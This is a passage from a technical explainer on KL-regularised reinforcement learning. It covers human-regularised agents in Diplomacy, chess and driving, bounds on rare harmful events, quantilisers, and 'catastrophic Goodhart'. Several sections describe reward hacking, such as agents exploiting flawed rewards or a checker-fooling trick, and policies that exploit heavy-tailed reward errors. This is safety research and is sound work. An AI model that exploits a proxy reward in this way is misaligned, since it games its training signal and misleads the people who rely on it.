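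To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem on which they could run training to convergence. They trained a small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on deciding whether digits were even or odd. They accepted any even digit as the label for an even one, so many different policies could achieve perfect accuracy. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. A quadratic function of the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The reverse KL explained 93%, and changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

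The researchers also tested whether the small divergence caused the reduced forgetting. They calculated which perfectly accurate labelling diverged least from the original network, then used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the advantage came from the small divergence rather than from reinforcement learning itself. On the science questions, methods that used the model's own samples moved less from the original model for the same performance, whether or not they trained on wrong answers.

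The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their measurements. They don't know why divergence on a new task damages old abilities. They also did not test the largest models, or methods that train on samples from older copies of the policy.

Their theorem, which needs the most caution, is that policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. If the starting model can give a correct answer and the policy can take any form, this is the starting model conditioned on being correct, which is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. The proof treats training as repeatedly selecting the correct samples and refitting the policy to them, and it assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, which is not generally true of neural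 networks. In the example, selecting and refitting keeps the ratio between the correct answers at 9 to 1, while ordinary gradient steps raise it to 80 to 1 at 99% accuracy. The policy trained with gradient steps is only 0.06 nats further from the starting model than it needs to be, but it has almost stopped giving the rarer correct answer.

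## How does the penalty make an agent act like its demonstrators?

In games, driving and robotics, the reference policy is often a model of recorded behaviour. Developers usually build it by behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on pairs of a situation and the action that a demonstrator took there. The loss is the same as in next-token pretraining, with actions in place of tokens. The best policy is again a tilted version of the reference:

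π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β ),

where Q(s, a) is the most that the agent can still earn, in reward minus penalty, after taking action a in situation s.

With a large β, the agent imitates its demonstrators, including their mistakes. With a small β, it pursues reward, but only through actions to which the clone gives some probability. People call the penalty conservative because an unusual action needs a large advantage to become likely. If the clone gives an action a probability of one in a million, that action must earn 13.8β more units of reward than the demonstrators' normal action to become as likely. That is a large advantage at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 it is only 0.14.

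Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that the penalty gives robots only limited safety guarantees during training, and that a poor reference can keep the policy from reaching good behaviour.

### Why imitation and self-play both fall short

Clones are often weaker than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of Maia, a family of chess programs trained to predict human moves. The strongest version learned from the games of players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess, but it plays below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

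The usual way to make a stronger player is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. It has no such guarantee when agents must cooperate, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example, since agents that learned from scratch to cooperate by sending messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

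Diplomacy is a good test of this problem. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Only one player can win, but winning almost always takes cooperation because units can support other players' units. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. DORA, an earlier self-play agent, reached a superhuman level in a two-player version without human data, but in the seven-player game it did poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

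### Searching near a human policy

Jacob and colleagues added planning to the clone. For chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Other researchers had shown that this search approximately maximises estimated value minus a KL penalty towards the policy that guides it. A constant in the search sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of human moves each program predicted correctly, with 50 simulated continuations per move.

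| Clone | No search | Constant = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Programs with a moderate penalty predicted human moves better than a clone trained only to imitate people, and those with a weak penalty predicted them worse. The gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. The gains are larger for stronger players, which fits the idea that strong players plan further ahead. With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the clone while predicting human moves better than it did. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

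Tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, so for Diplomacy the researchers developed an algorithm called piKL-hedge. On each turn it samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the clone. It then repeats two steps:

1. Each player draws an action from π(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + β · ln π₀(a)] / (κ + β) ), where Q(a) is the action's average reward so far against the other players' choices.
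2. A value network, trained on human games, estimates the reward of each player's possible actions against the others' latest choices, and the algorithm updates the averages.

The number κ shrinks towards zero as the steps repeat. At κ = 0 the rule becomes π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β), the tilted distribution. Each player's Q depends on what the others do, so the algorithm looks for an equilibrium in which every player has the best policy given the others' policies and the penalty. The agent plays the average of the policies from all the repetitions.

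Jacob and colleagues measured human-likeness by how well an agent predicted orders in 226 human games held out of training. They measured strength in 700 games against six copies of the clone, where an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1% of orders.

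They also proved that the agent's KL divergence from the clone settles at no more than the maximum reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The limit at β = 0.001 is too loose to show that the agent stayed human-like, so the evidence for that comes from its predictions.

### The Diplomacy agent

Bakhtin and colleagues extended this search into a training method and used it to build an agent, Diplodocus. They replaced the single β with a range of values, because people differ in how closely they follow common habits. During each search, the algorithm repeatedly draws a β for every player, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent then plays the policy for the lowest value. It therefore models the other players as acting in fairly human ways while pursuing reward more freely itself. On the first turn, the agent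 uses larger values, which produce more varied and more human openings.

In training, copies of the agent play each other and use this search on every turn. One network learns from the results to predict the value of positions, and another learns to propose the actions that the search favours. The human clone stays fixed. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with minimum penalties of 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively.

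They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six anonymous human players. The rankings use Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. The table also gives scores from games among a mixed population of computer agents. BRBot trained against copies of the clone, with no penalty on its own policy.

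| Agent | Score among agents | Score among people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranges are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, about 14 points, so the tournament gives good evidence that human data helps an agent play with people. The stronger evidence for the penalty itself comes from the games among agents, where Diplodocus led BRBot by at least 10 points.

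Starting self-play from a human policy was not enough to keep an agent's predictions of human moves accurate. An agent called DNVI started from the clone but had no penalty for moving away from it. Its predictions got worse as training went on, and it scored 15% among agents. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

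### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Driving also depends on shared conventions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in self-play favours one side of the road over the other. They trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving and used it as the reference policy for self-play in a simulator. The only reward was for reaching a destination. They tested each policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes, where it controlled one car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

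| Policy | Reached its goal | Went off the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play alone | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play methods reached their goals about equally often when each policy controlled every car. The penalty helped mainly when the other cars behaved like people. It also did not make the agent copy every flaw in its data. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of errors in the recordings, while the regularised agents left the road in 2% to 4% of cases on the training scenes.

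*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with a faster simulator and 20 billion steps of experience, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of human data reduced collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving had a rate of 1.6%. But the share of cars that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the penalty, so overall success barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Recorded cars can't react to the agent, so neither driving study shows how people would respond to it.

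Both studies penalise the forward KL, averaged over the situations that the trained policy reaches, so their optimum is not the tilted distribution. Jacob and colleagues used both directions, in different games, and did not find the choice of direction critical.

### What the reference is allowed to see

A reference can also come from an agent's own solutions to earlier tasks. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) call such a reference a behaviour prior. They train a policy and a prior together on many related tasks, but hide some information from the prior, such as which task the agent is doing. The best prior is then a mixture of the policies for all the tasks, weighted by how likely each task is given what has happened so far.

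Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and turns left in half of its tasks and right in the other half. A prior that doesn't receive the task as input can learn how to walk, but can only give each turn a probability of one half. The penalty is zero along the corridor and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at the turn. If the prior received all of the policy's inputs, it would copy the policy, and the penalty would no longer encourage general habits.

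The same pattern appeared in a simulated humanoid that walked to a series of targets. The prior received only information about the body's joints and movement. The KL divergence between policy and prior was low while the humanoid walked, but rose sharply each time it had to turn towards a new target.

Tirumala and colleagues varied the information given to the prior in a harder task. A four-legged walker had to push a box to one place and then go to another. It earned 10 points for each part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. Many policies learned only the easier part, walking to the second place.

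| Information given to the prior | Habit it learned |
|---|---|
| Body only | Wandering around |
| Body and box | Moving the box around |
| Body and target locations | Walking towards targets |

The policy learned fastest when the prior received information about the body and the box. In tasks that involved only walking, a prior that received information about just the body tended to work best. No choice of inputs is best for every task, because a prior that favours pushing boxes would be a handicap in a task that punished touching them.

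The prior's memory matters in the same way. In another experiment, an agent visited a series of targets, each of which depended on the previous two. A prior with memory learned which orders were common, while one without it visited the targets roughly at random. Both sped up learning on a new task with a fixed order, but the prior with memory helped more. That order was common in the original tasks, so the experiment does not show how the prior would affect learning an unusual one.

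### When the clone is overconfident

The penalty works only if the clone gives sensible probabilities in the situations that the agent reaches. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that common clones fail to do this in robot control. Actions there are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint, and the clone usually predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The curve is narrow near the demonstrations, because the experts acted consistently, but it becomes even narrower away from them, where the clone has no basis for its prediction.

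Suppose the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The reverse KL is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The clone's variance, σ₀², is in the denominator, so the penalty becomes very large as the variance shrinks. The table shows the effect for a policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the clone's. The last column is the slope of the penalty with respect to the policy's mean.

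| Clone's standard deviation | Penalty (nats) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

In the last row, the penalty far outweighs any ordinary reward and pulls the policy towards the clone's action, which has little basis in the demonstrations. The forward KL would be only 14.3 nats, because it divides by the policy's variance instead of the clone's, but it would still pull the policy towards the same bad action.

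Rudner and colleagues tested whether the narrow curves cause the trouble by fixing the clone's mean predictions, which earned 60% of the best possible return, and changing only the variance. With smaller variances, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the agent's returns fell or collapsed. Adding a bonus for randomness when training the clone did not prevent the problem, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent it. A minimum variance limits the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor predictions.

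One fix is to replace the neural-network clone with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones. Its predictions are less certain in less familiar situations, so the penalty is strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. On a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, an agent trained this way with 25 demonstrations reached a stable 90% success rate after 100,000 steps. The best earlier method needed about four times as many steps.

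In the clearest test, on the door task, every reference made the same mean predictions and differed only in how it estimated uncertainty. Agents with neural-network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On a simulated running task, agents did as well with one demonstration as with fifteen.

The repair requires more computation. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training on the running task took 47 seconds instead of 12, and the computation needed for each evaluation grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. The repair also makes the reference allow a wider range of actions in new situations, which helps an agent explore but is a drawback if the penalty is supposed to keep the agent safe there.

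### Learning from logged data alone

In offline learning, an agent cannot try out actions during training, for example because experiments would be too dangerous. It has only a fixed log of past decisions and their results, and must estimate the value of actions that appear rarely or never in that log. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it will often pick one whose value it has overestimated, and no new experience will correct the error. A KL penalty for departing from the policy that produced the log favours actions for which there is data.

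Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, asks how much data this takes when the environment responds at random. The answer depends on K, the number of combinations of situation and action; H, the effective number of steps that matter; and C, the largest factor by which the optimal policy visits any combination more often than the log does. In the worst case, a policy whose expected shortfall from the optimum is ε needs a number of logged steps proportional to at least

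K · C · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) ),

when ε is small. The shortfall counts the penalty as well as the reward. The formula shows a benefit of the penalty: when ε is smaller than β, halving the error takes twice as much data, whereas without a penalty it takes four times as much.

Liu also proves that a pessimistic algorithm comes close to this minimum when the log consists of independent samples and β is at least 1.4H. The algorithm subtracts a margin from each estimated value, with larger margins where data is scarce. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a β that large lets the optimal policy at most roughly double an action's probability in any situation. The strongest guarantee therefore covers agents that stay close to their demonstrators. For smaller β, Liu's general guarantee requires more data.

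Even a log produced by the reference policy may miss events that matter to the optimal policy. The earlier limit on how far the tilt can raise a probability, here a factor of exp(H/β), holds if the environment is deterministic and the task has a fixed length of H steps. It can fail when the environment responds randomly, so Liu replaces it with a weaker limit, under which an event that is rare for the optimal policy can be far rarer in the log. At large β, this weaker limit is enough for the pessimistic algorithm to learn without further assumptions about what the log covers.

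A penalty alone does not always make offline learning reliable. A simpler algorithm treats the averages in the log as exact and computes the best KL-regularised policy from them. Liu shows that when β is small and the log contains many rarely tried actions, this algorithm can lose a constant fraction of the maximum possible reward. A larger log does not prevent this loss if the number of rarely tried actions grows with it. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this failure.

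## How strong a guarantee does a small KL divergence give?

If the reference policy does serious harm only very rarely, a policy with a small KL divergence from it should also be fairly safe. How safe it is depends on how the divergence compares with ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of doing the harm. The harm stays unlikely if the divergence is much smaller than ln(1/p), but can become certain once the divergence reaches ln(1/p).

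### A bound on rare events

Let p be the probability of some event under the reference and q its probability under the trained policy. The event can be a single answer or any set of answers, such as all those that reveal a password. Sorting answers into those inside the event and those outside it can only lower the measured KL divergence, because it ignores all differences within each group. A total divergence of K nats therefore implies

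q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is q · ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a two-way choice, which is at most ln 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-million event, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so the formula limits its new probability to 12% under a budget of 1 nat and to 77% under 10 nats. Solving the first inequality exactly gives tighter limits of 9.5% and 76%. With a budget of 13.8 nats, the policy can make the event certain. The table gives the exact limits for three reference probabilities.

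| KL budget (nats) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 4.6 | 75% | 38% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 39% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% | 53% |

The limit depends on the logarithm of p, so it falls slowly as an event becomes rarer under the reference. Making the event a million times rarer cuts the limit only by about half.

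A policy can reach these limits by keeping the reference's relative probabilities among outcomes inside the event and among those outside it, and changing only the event's total probability. This policy is the tilted distribution for a reward that is higher by a fixed amount inside the event. If harmful answers receive such a bonus, the optimum of KL-regularised training makes them as likely as any policy with the same divergence could.

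Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL constraint ensures that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. The bound supports this only when the KL budget is far below ln(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability under the base policy. Under Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 48% and 76% respectively.

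A KL budget for each answer also guarantees little about a long series of answers. At 0.1 nats per answer, a policy can produce the one-in-a-million event in 1.2% of its answers, so it is almost certain to produce it at least once in a thousand answers. For the reference, that probability is about 0.1%.

### Quantilisers

A limit on how many times more likely any action can become gives a much stronger guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantiliser, an agent with such a limit. The abstract of her paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), motivates the design with the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. That agent's utility function leaves out something its operators care about.

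A quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest utility that the trusted distribution exceeds with probability at most f. Ignoring ties at the cut-off, the quantiliser's policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) / f for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others.

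No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

E[ c(a) ] under π ≤ (1/f) · E[ c(a) ] under π₀.

If the trusted distribution causes 0.001 units of harm on average, a quantiliser that samples from its top 1% causes at most 0.1 units on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function.

Sampling from the top fraction f of the trusted distribution means conditioning the distribution on that fraction, so by the earlier formula the KL divergence is ln(1/f) nats, or 4.6 nats for the top 1%. At that setting, the quantiliser can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, while an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence can raise it to about 38%.

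Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, so an event's probability rises at most n-fold. The tilted distribution raises an event's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β), as derived earlier for rewards between 0 and R. With R = 1, a β of 0.22 gives about the same hundredfold cap as the top-1% quantiliser. In all three cases, the guarantee comes from how the policy is constructed and could not be inferred from the KL divergence alone.

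### Objections to quantilisers

The guarantee weakens as the quantiliser becomes more capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers a quantiliser built on a model of human actions, where a single sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. If a task needs a solution that the model produces once in a million attempts, f must be about one in a million, and the cap on harm rises a millionfold. Finding the solution takes about a million draws, which makes the method inefficient compared with training a better model. A commenter replied that, on tasks that need only light filtering, quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents not based on generative models.

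*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose f. Lowering f seems to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists a quantiliser that adapts its own threshold as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

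The guarantee can weaken when an agent makes repeated decisions. If the agent samples from the top 1% at each of three steps, a sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The hundredfold cap applies to each step, which is enough if the harms from the steps add up, but not if the harm comes from the combination. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps by assuming a form of independence between the harms.

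The cost bound also assumes that the utility function errs by leaving out harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the stated reward plus a hidden part, which averages −k or higher over the demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's average true performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/f, and Taylor showed that no other policy has a better guarantee of this kind. If the hidden part can be positive without limit, large hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset serious harm in others, and the quantiliser may select only the harmful ones. If the hidden part is unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

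Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while true performance depended on how long it stayed up and how far it moved. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilisers did better than those agents. The top-1% quantiliser also did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The pinball result does not contradict the theorem, because the trained quantilisers only approximated the ideal policy.

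### When the reward has a heavy tail

A rare event can still dominate an average, so event probabilities are only part of the problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps V high when training maximises U.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference at the same time.

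The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t from its original value F(t) to c/t, keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. These answers contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( 1/F(t) ).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, F(t) = t⁻³, with an exponential one, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, for c = 10. In each case the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

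| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The policy in the last row acts like the reference in all but one answer in a million, yet has a much higher average reward. If true utility has a light tail, a vanishing KL divergence keeps average utility at the reference's level. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while utility does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

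In this case the policy is useless rather than disastrous, because it still behaves almost exactly like the reference. But the same theorem implies that if the harm done by the reference's actions is heavy-tailed, as it might be where a rare accident can be enormous, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can cause arbitrarily large expected harm.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference is infinite, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely drive both the reward and the KL divergence towards infinity. Under a fixed KL cap, they think low utility is likely. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward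 and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits are extreme enough, the agent gains the most reward by giving up quality to make them more extreme.

The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with a checker that gives only 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(K/2), which is 0.1 when K is 0.02 nats. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so strictly speaking its rewards are always bounded, and the theorem matters only when their range is very large.

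A bounded reward can still be exploited at a small β. Suppose the reference uses a trick that fools the checker once in a million attempts and otherwise earns nothing. The tilted distribution uses the trick 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Clipping an unbounded reward can also introduce an error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping removes a stock-trading agent's incentive to distinguish between huge gains of different sizes, or between huge losses.

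### When the errors have light tails

Kwa and colleagues also show that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), independence means that the tilt changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if V were the whole reward. This argument needs tails thin enough for the tilted distribution to exist at every β.

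For example, suppose the utility V and the error X are normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The tilt raises average utility by 1/β and average error by 4/β, so utility rises even though error accounts for four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward.

Strong selection for proxy reward can fail to raise average utility even when the errors average zero at every level of utility. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, utility V has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre answers that the reward model greatly overrates. As selection gets stronger, average utility returns to zero, its value under the reference.

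The contrast between heavy and light tails also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues studied conditioning on U being above a threshold, which is close to what a quantiliser does. When the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises, because a very large U is then most likely due to one extreme error. A quantiliser can therefore lose its usefulness in this way, although its cap on harmful actions still holds. This heavy-tailed result requires slightly stronger conditions than the KL theorem does. When the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, average utility rises without limit.

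To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring answers would raise it far more at the same divergence.

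These tests suggest light tails, but they cover only two fairly small models and cannot rule out extreme rewards that the search missed. They also measured the reward rather than its error, and Kwa and colleagues expect errors to depend on utility in practice. Light tails alone therefore do not show that the penalty protects utility, so experiments on overoptimisation are also needed.

### Other measures of distance

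The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting this distance works badly even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Under such a limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward, because total variation treats moving probability to a common action the same as moving it to one the reference would never take. With a cap of 0.1, the policy moves as much probability as it can, up to 10%, from worse actions to the best one. The limit is therefore unsuitable if reward-maximising behaviour is dangerous.

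The KL divergence gives a stronger guarantee, because if it is finite, the policy never does anything that the reference never does. This rarely helps with language models, since they normally give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

The chi-squared divergence punishes large increases more severely than KL does. It is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

If a policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most χ², an event's probability can rise from p to at most p + √(p(1 − p)χ²). The table uses the top-1% quantiliser's distance from the reference on four measures. For each measure, it shows the highest probability that any policy at the same distance could give to an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference.

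| Measure | Value for the top-1% quantiliser | Limit for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1.0% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

The chi-squared divergence also gives a bound for many heavy-tailed errors. If a reward's error has standard deviation σ under the reference, the error's average under the policy can exceed its average under the reference by at most σ · √χ². This holds for any error with finite variance, including the heavy-tailed distribution in the earlier table. The KL divergence falls towards zero down that table, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to a billion. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out the construction in the proof.

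The optimal policy changes as well. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive it for a family of penalties that includes KL and half the chi-squared divergence. With the latter, the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − ν)/β ),

where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, answers A, B and C get probabilities of 0.25, 0.68 and 0.06, compared with 0.10, 0.31 and 0.59 under the KL penalty. The same β does not make the two penalties equally strict, but the difference in shape is general. Chi-squared is more cautious about raising rare answers, including good ones, and at a small β it removes low-reward answers completely.

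Laidlaw and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty to differences in the states that an agent visits. Small changes in its actions can add up to very different outcomes, as when a car steers slightly to one side at every step. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective for this reason, but applying it to visited states would not remove its weakness with heavy tails. Huang and colleagues, whose analysis of best-of-n sampling came up earlier, apply a chi-squared penalty to differences in a language model's answers.

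### Robustness to a wrong reward

The KL-regularised objective can also be read as a guarantee about reward. Brekelmans and colleagues show that it equals the lowest average reward a policy could earn if an imagined adversary altered the reward function within a definite set. Write Δ(y) for the amount by which the original reward overrates answer y, so that the altered reward is r′(y) = r(y) − Δ(y). In the notation used here, for a single decision,

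J(π) = min E[ r′(y) ] over all alterations with Σ π₀(y) · exp( Δ(y)/β ) ≤ 1.

To see why, apply Jensen's inequality as in the derivation of the evidence lower bound. For any Δ, the average overrating under π is at most

β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · ln Σ π₀(y) · exp( Δ(y)/β ).

The second term is zero or negative for every alteration in the set, so the policy loses at most β times its KL divergence, which equals the penalty. The worst alteration is Δ(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which lowers the reward most for the answers the policy has made much more likely.

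In the three-answer example at β = 1, the worst alteration for the tilted distribution is −0.524 for A, 0.476 for B and 2.476 for C. This gives every answer an altered reward of 0.524, which is the maximum value of the objective. Changing the policy therefore can't increase its expected altered reward, which is the usual condition for an equilibrium between two opponents.

A larger β allows larger alterations but lowers the guaranteed reward. The set also excludes some ordinary errors. Suppose the reward is right about A and B but overrates C by 3, so C is really worth 0. The sum is then 0.99 + 0.01 · e³ = 1.19, which exceeds 1, so this error is outside the set. The tilted distribution's true average reward is 0.467, which is above the reference's 0.29 but below the minimum of 0.524 guaranteed for errors in the set. An error that overrates one answer is in the set only if the original reward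 also underrates another answer enough to compensate.

For an error outside the set, the guaranteed minimum falls by β · ln Σ π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β), which is 0.17 here. If the error is normally distributed under the reference with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the reduction is σ²/(2β). With σ = 0.5, the minimum falls by 0.125 at β = 1 and by 1.25 at β = 0.1. If the overrating is heavy-tailed, the reduction is infinite and no guarantee remains, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

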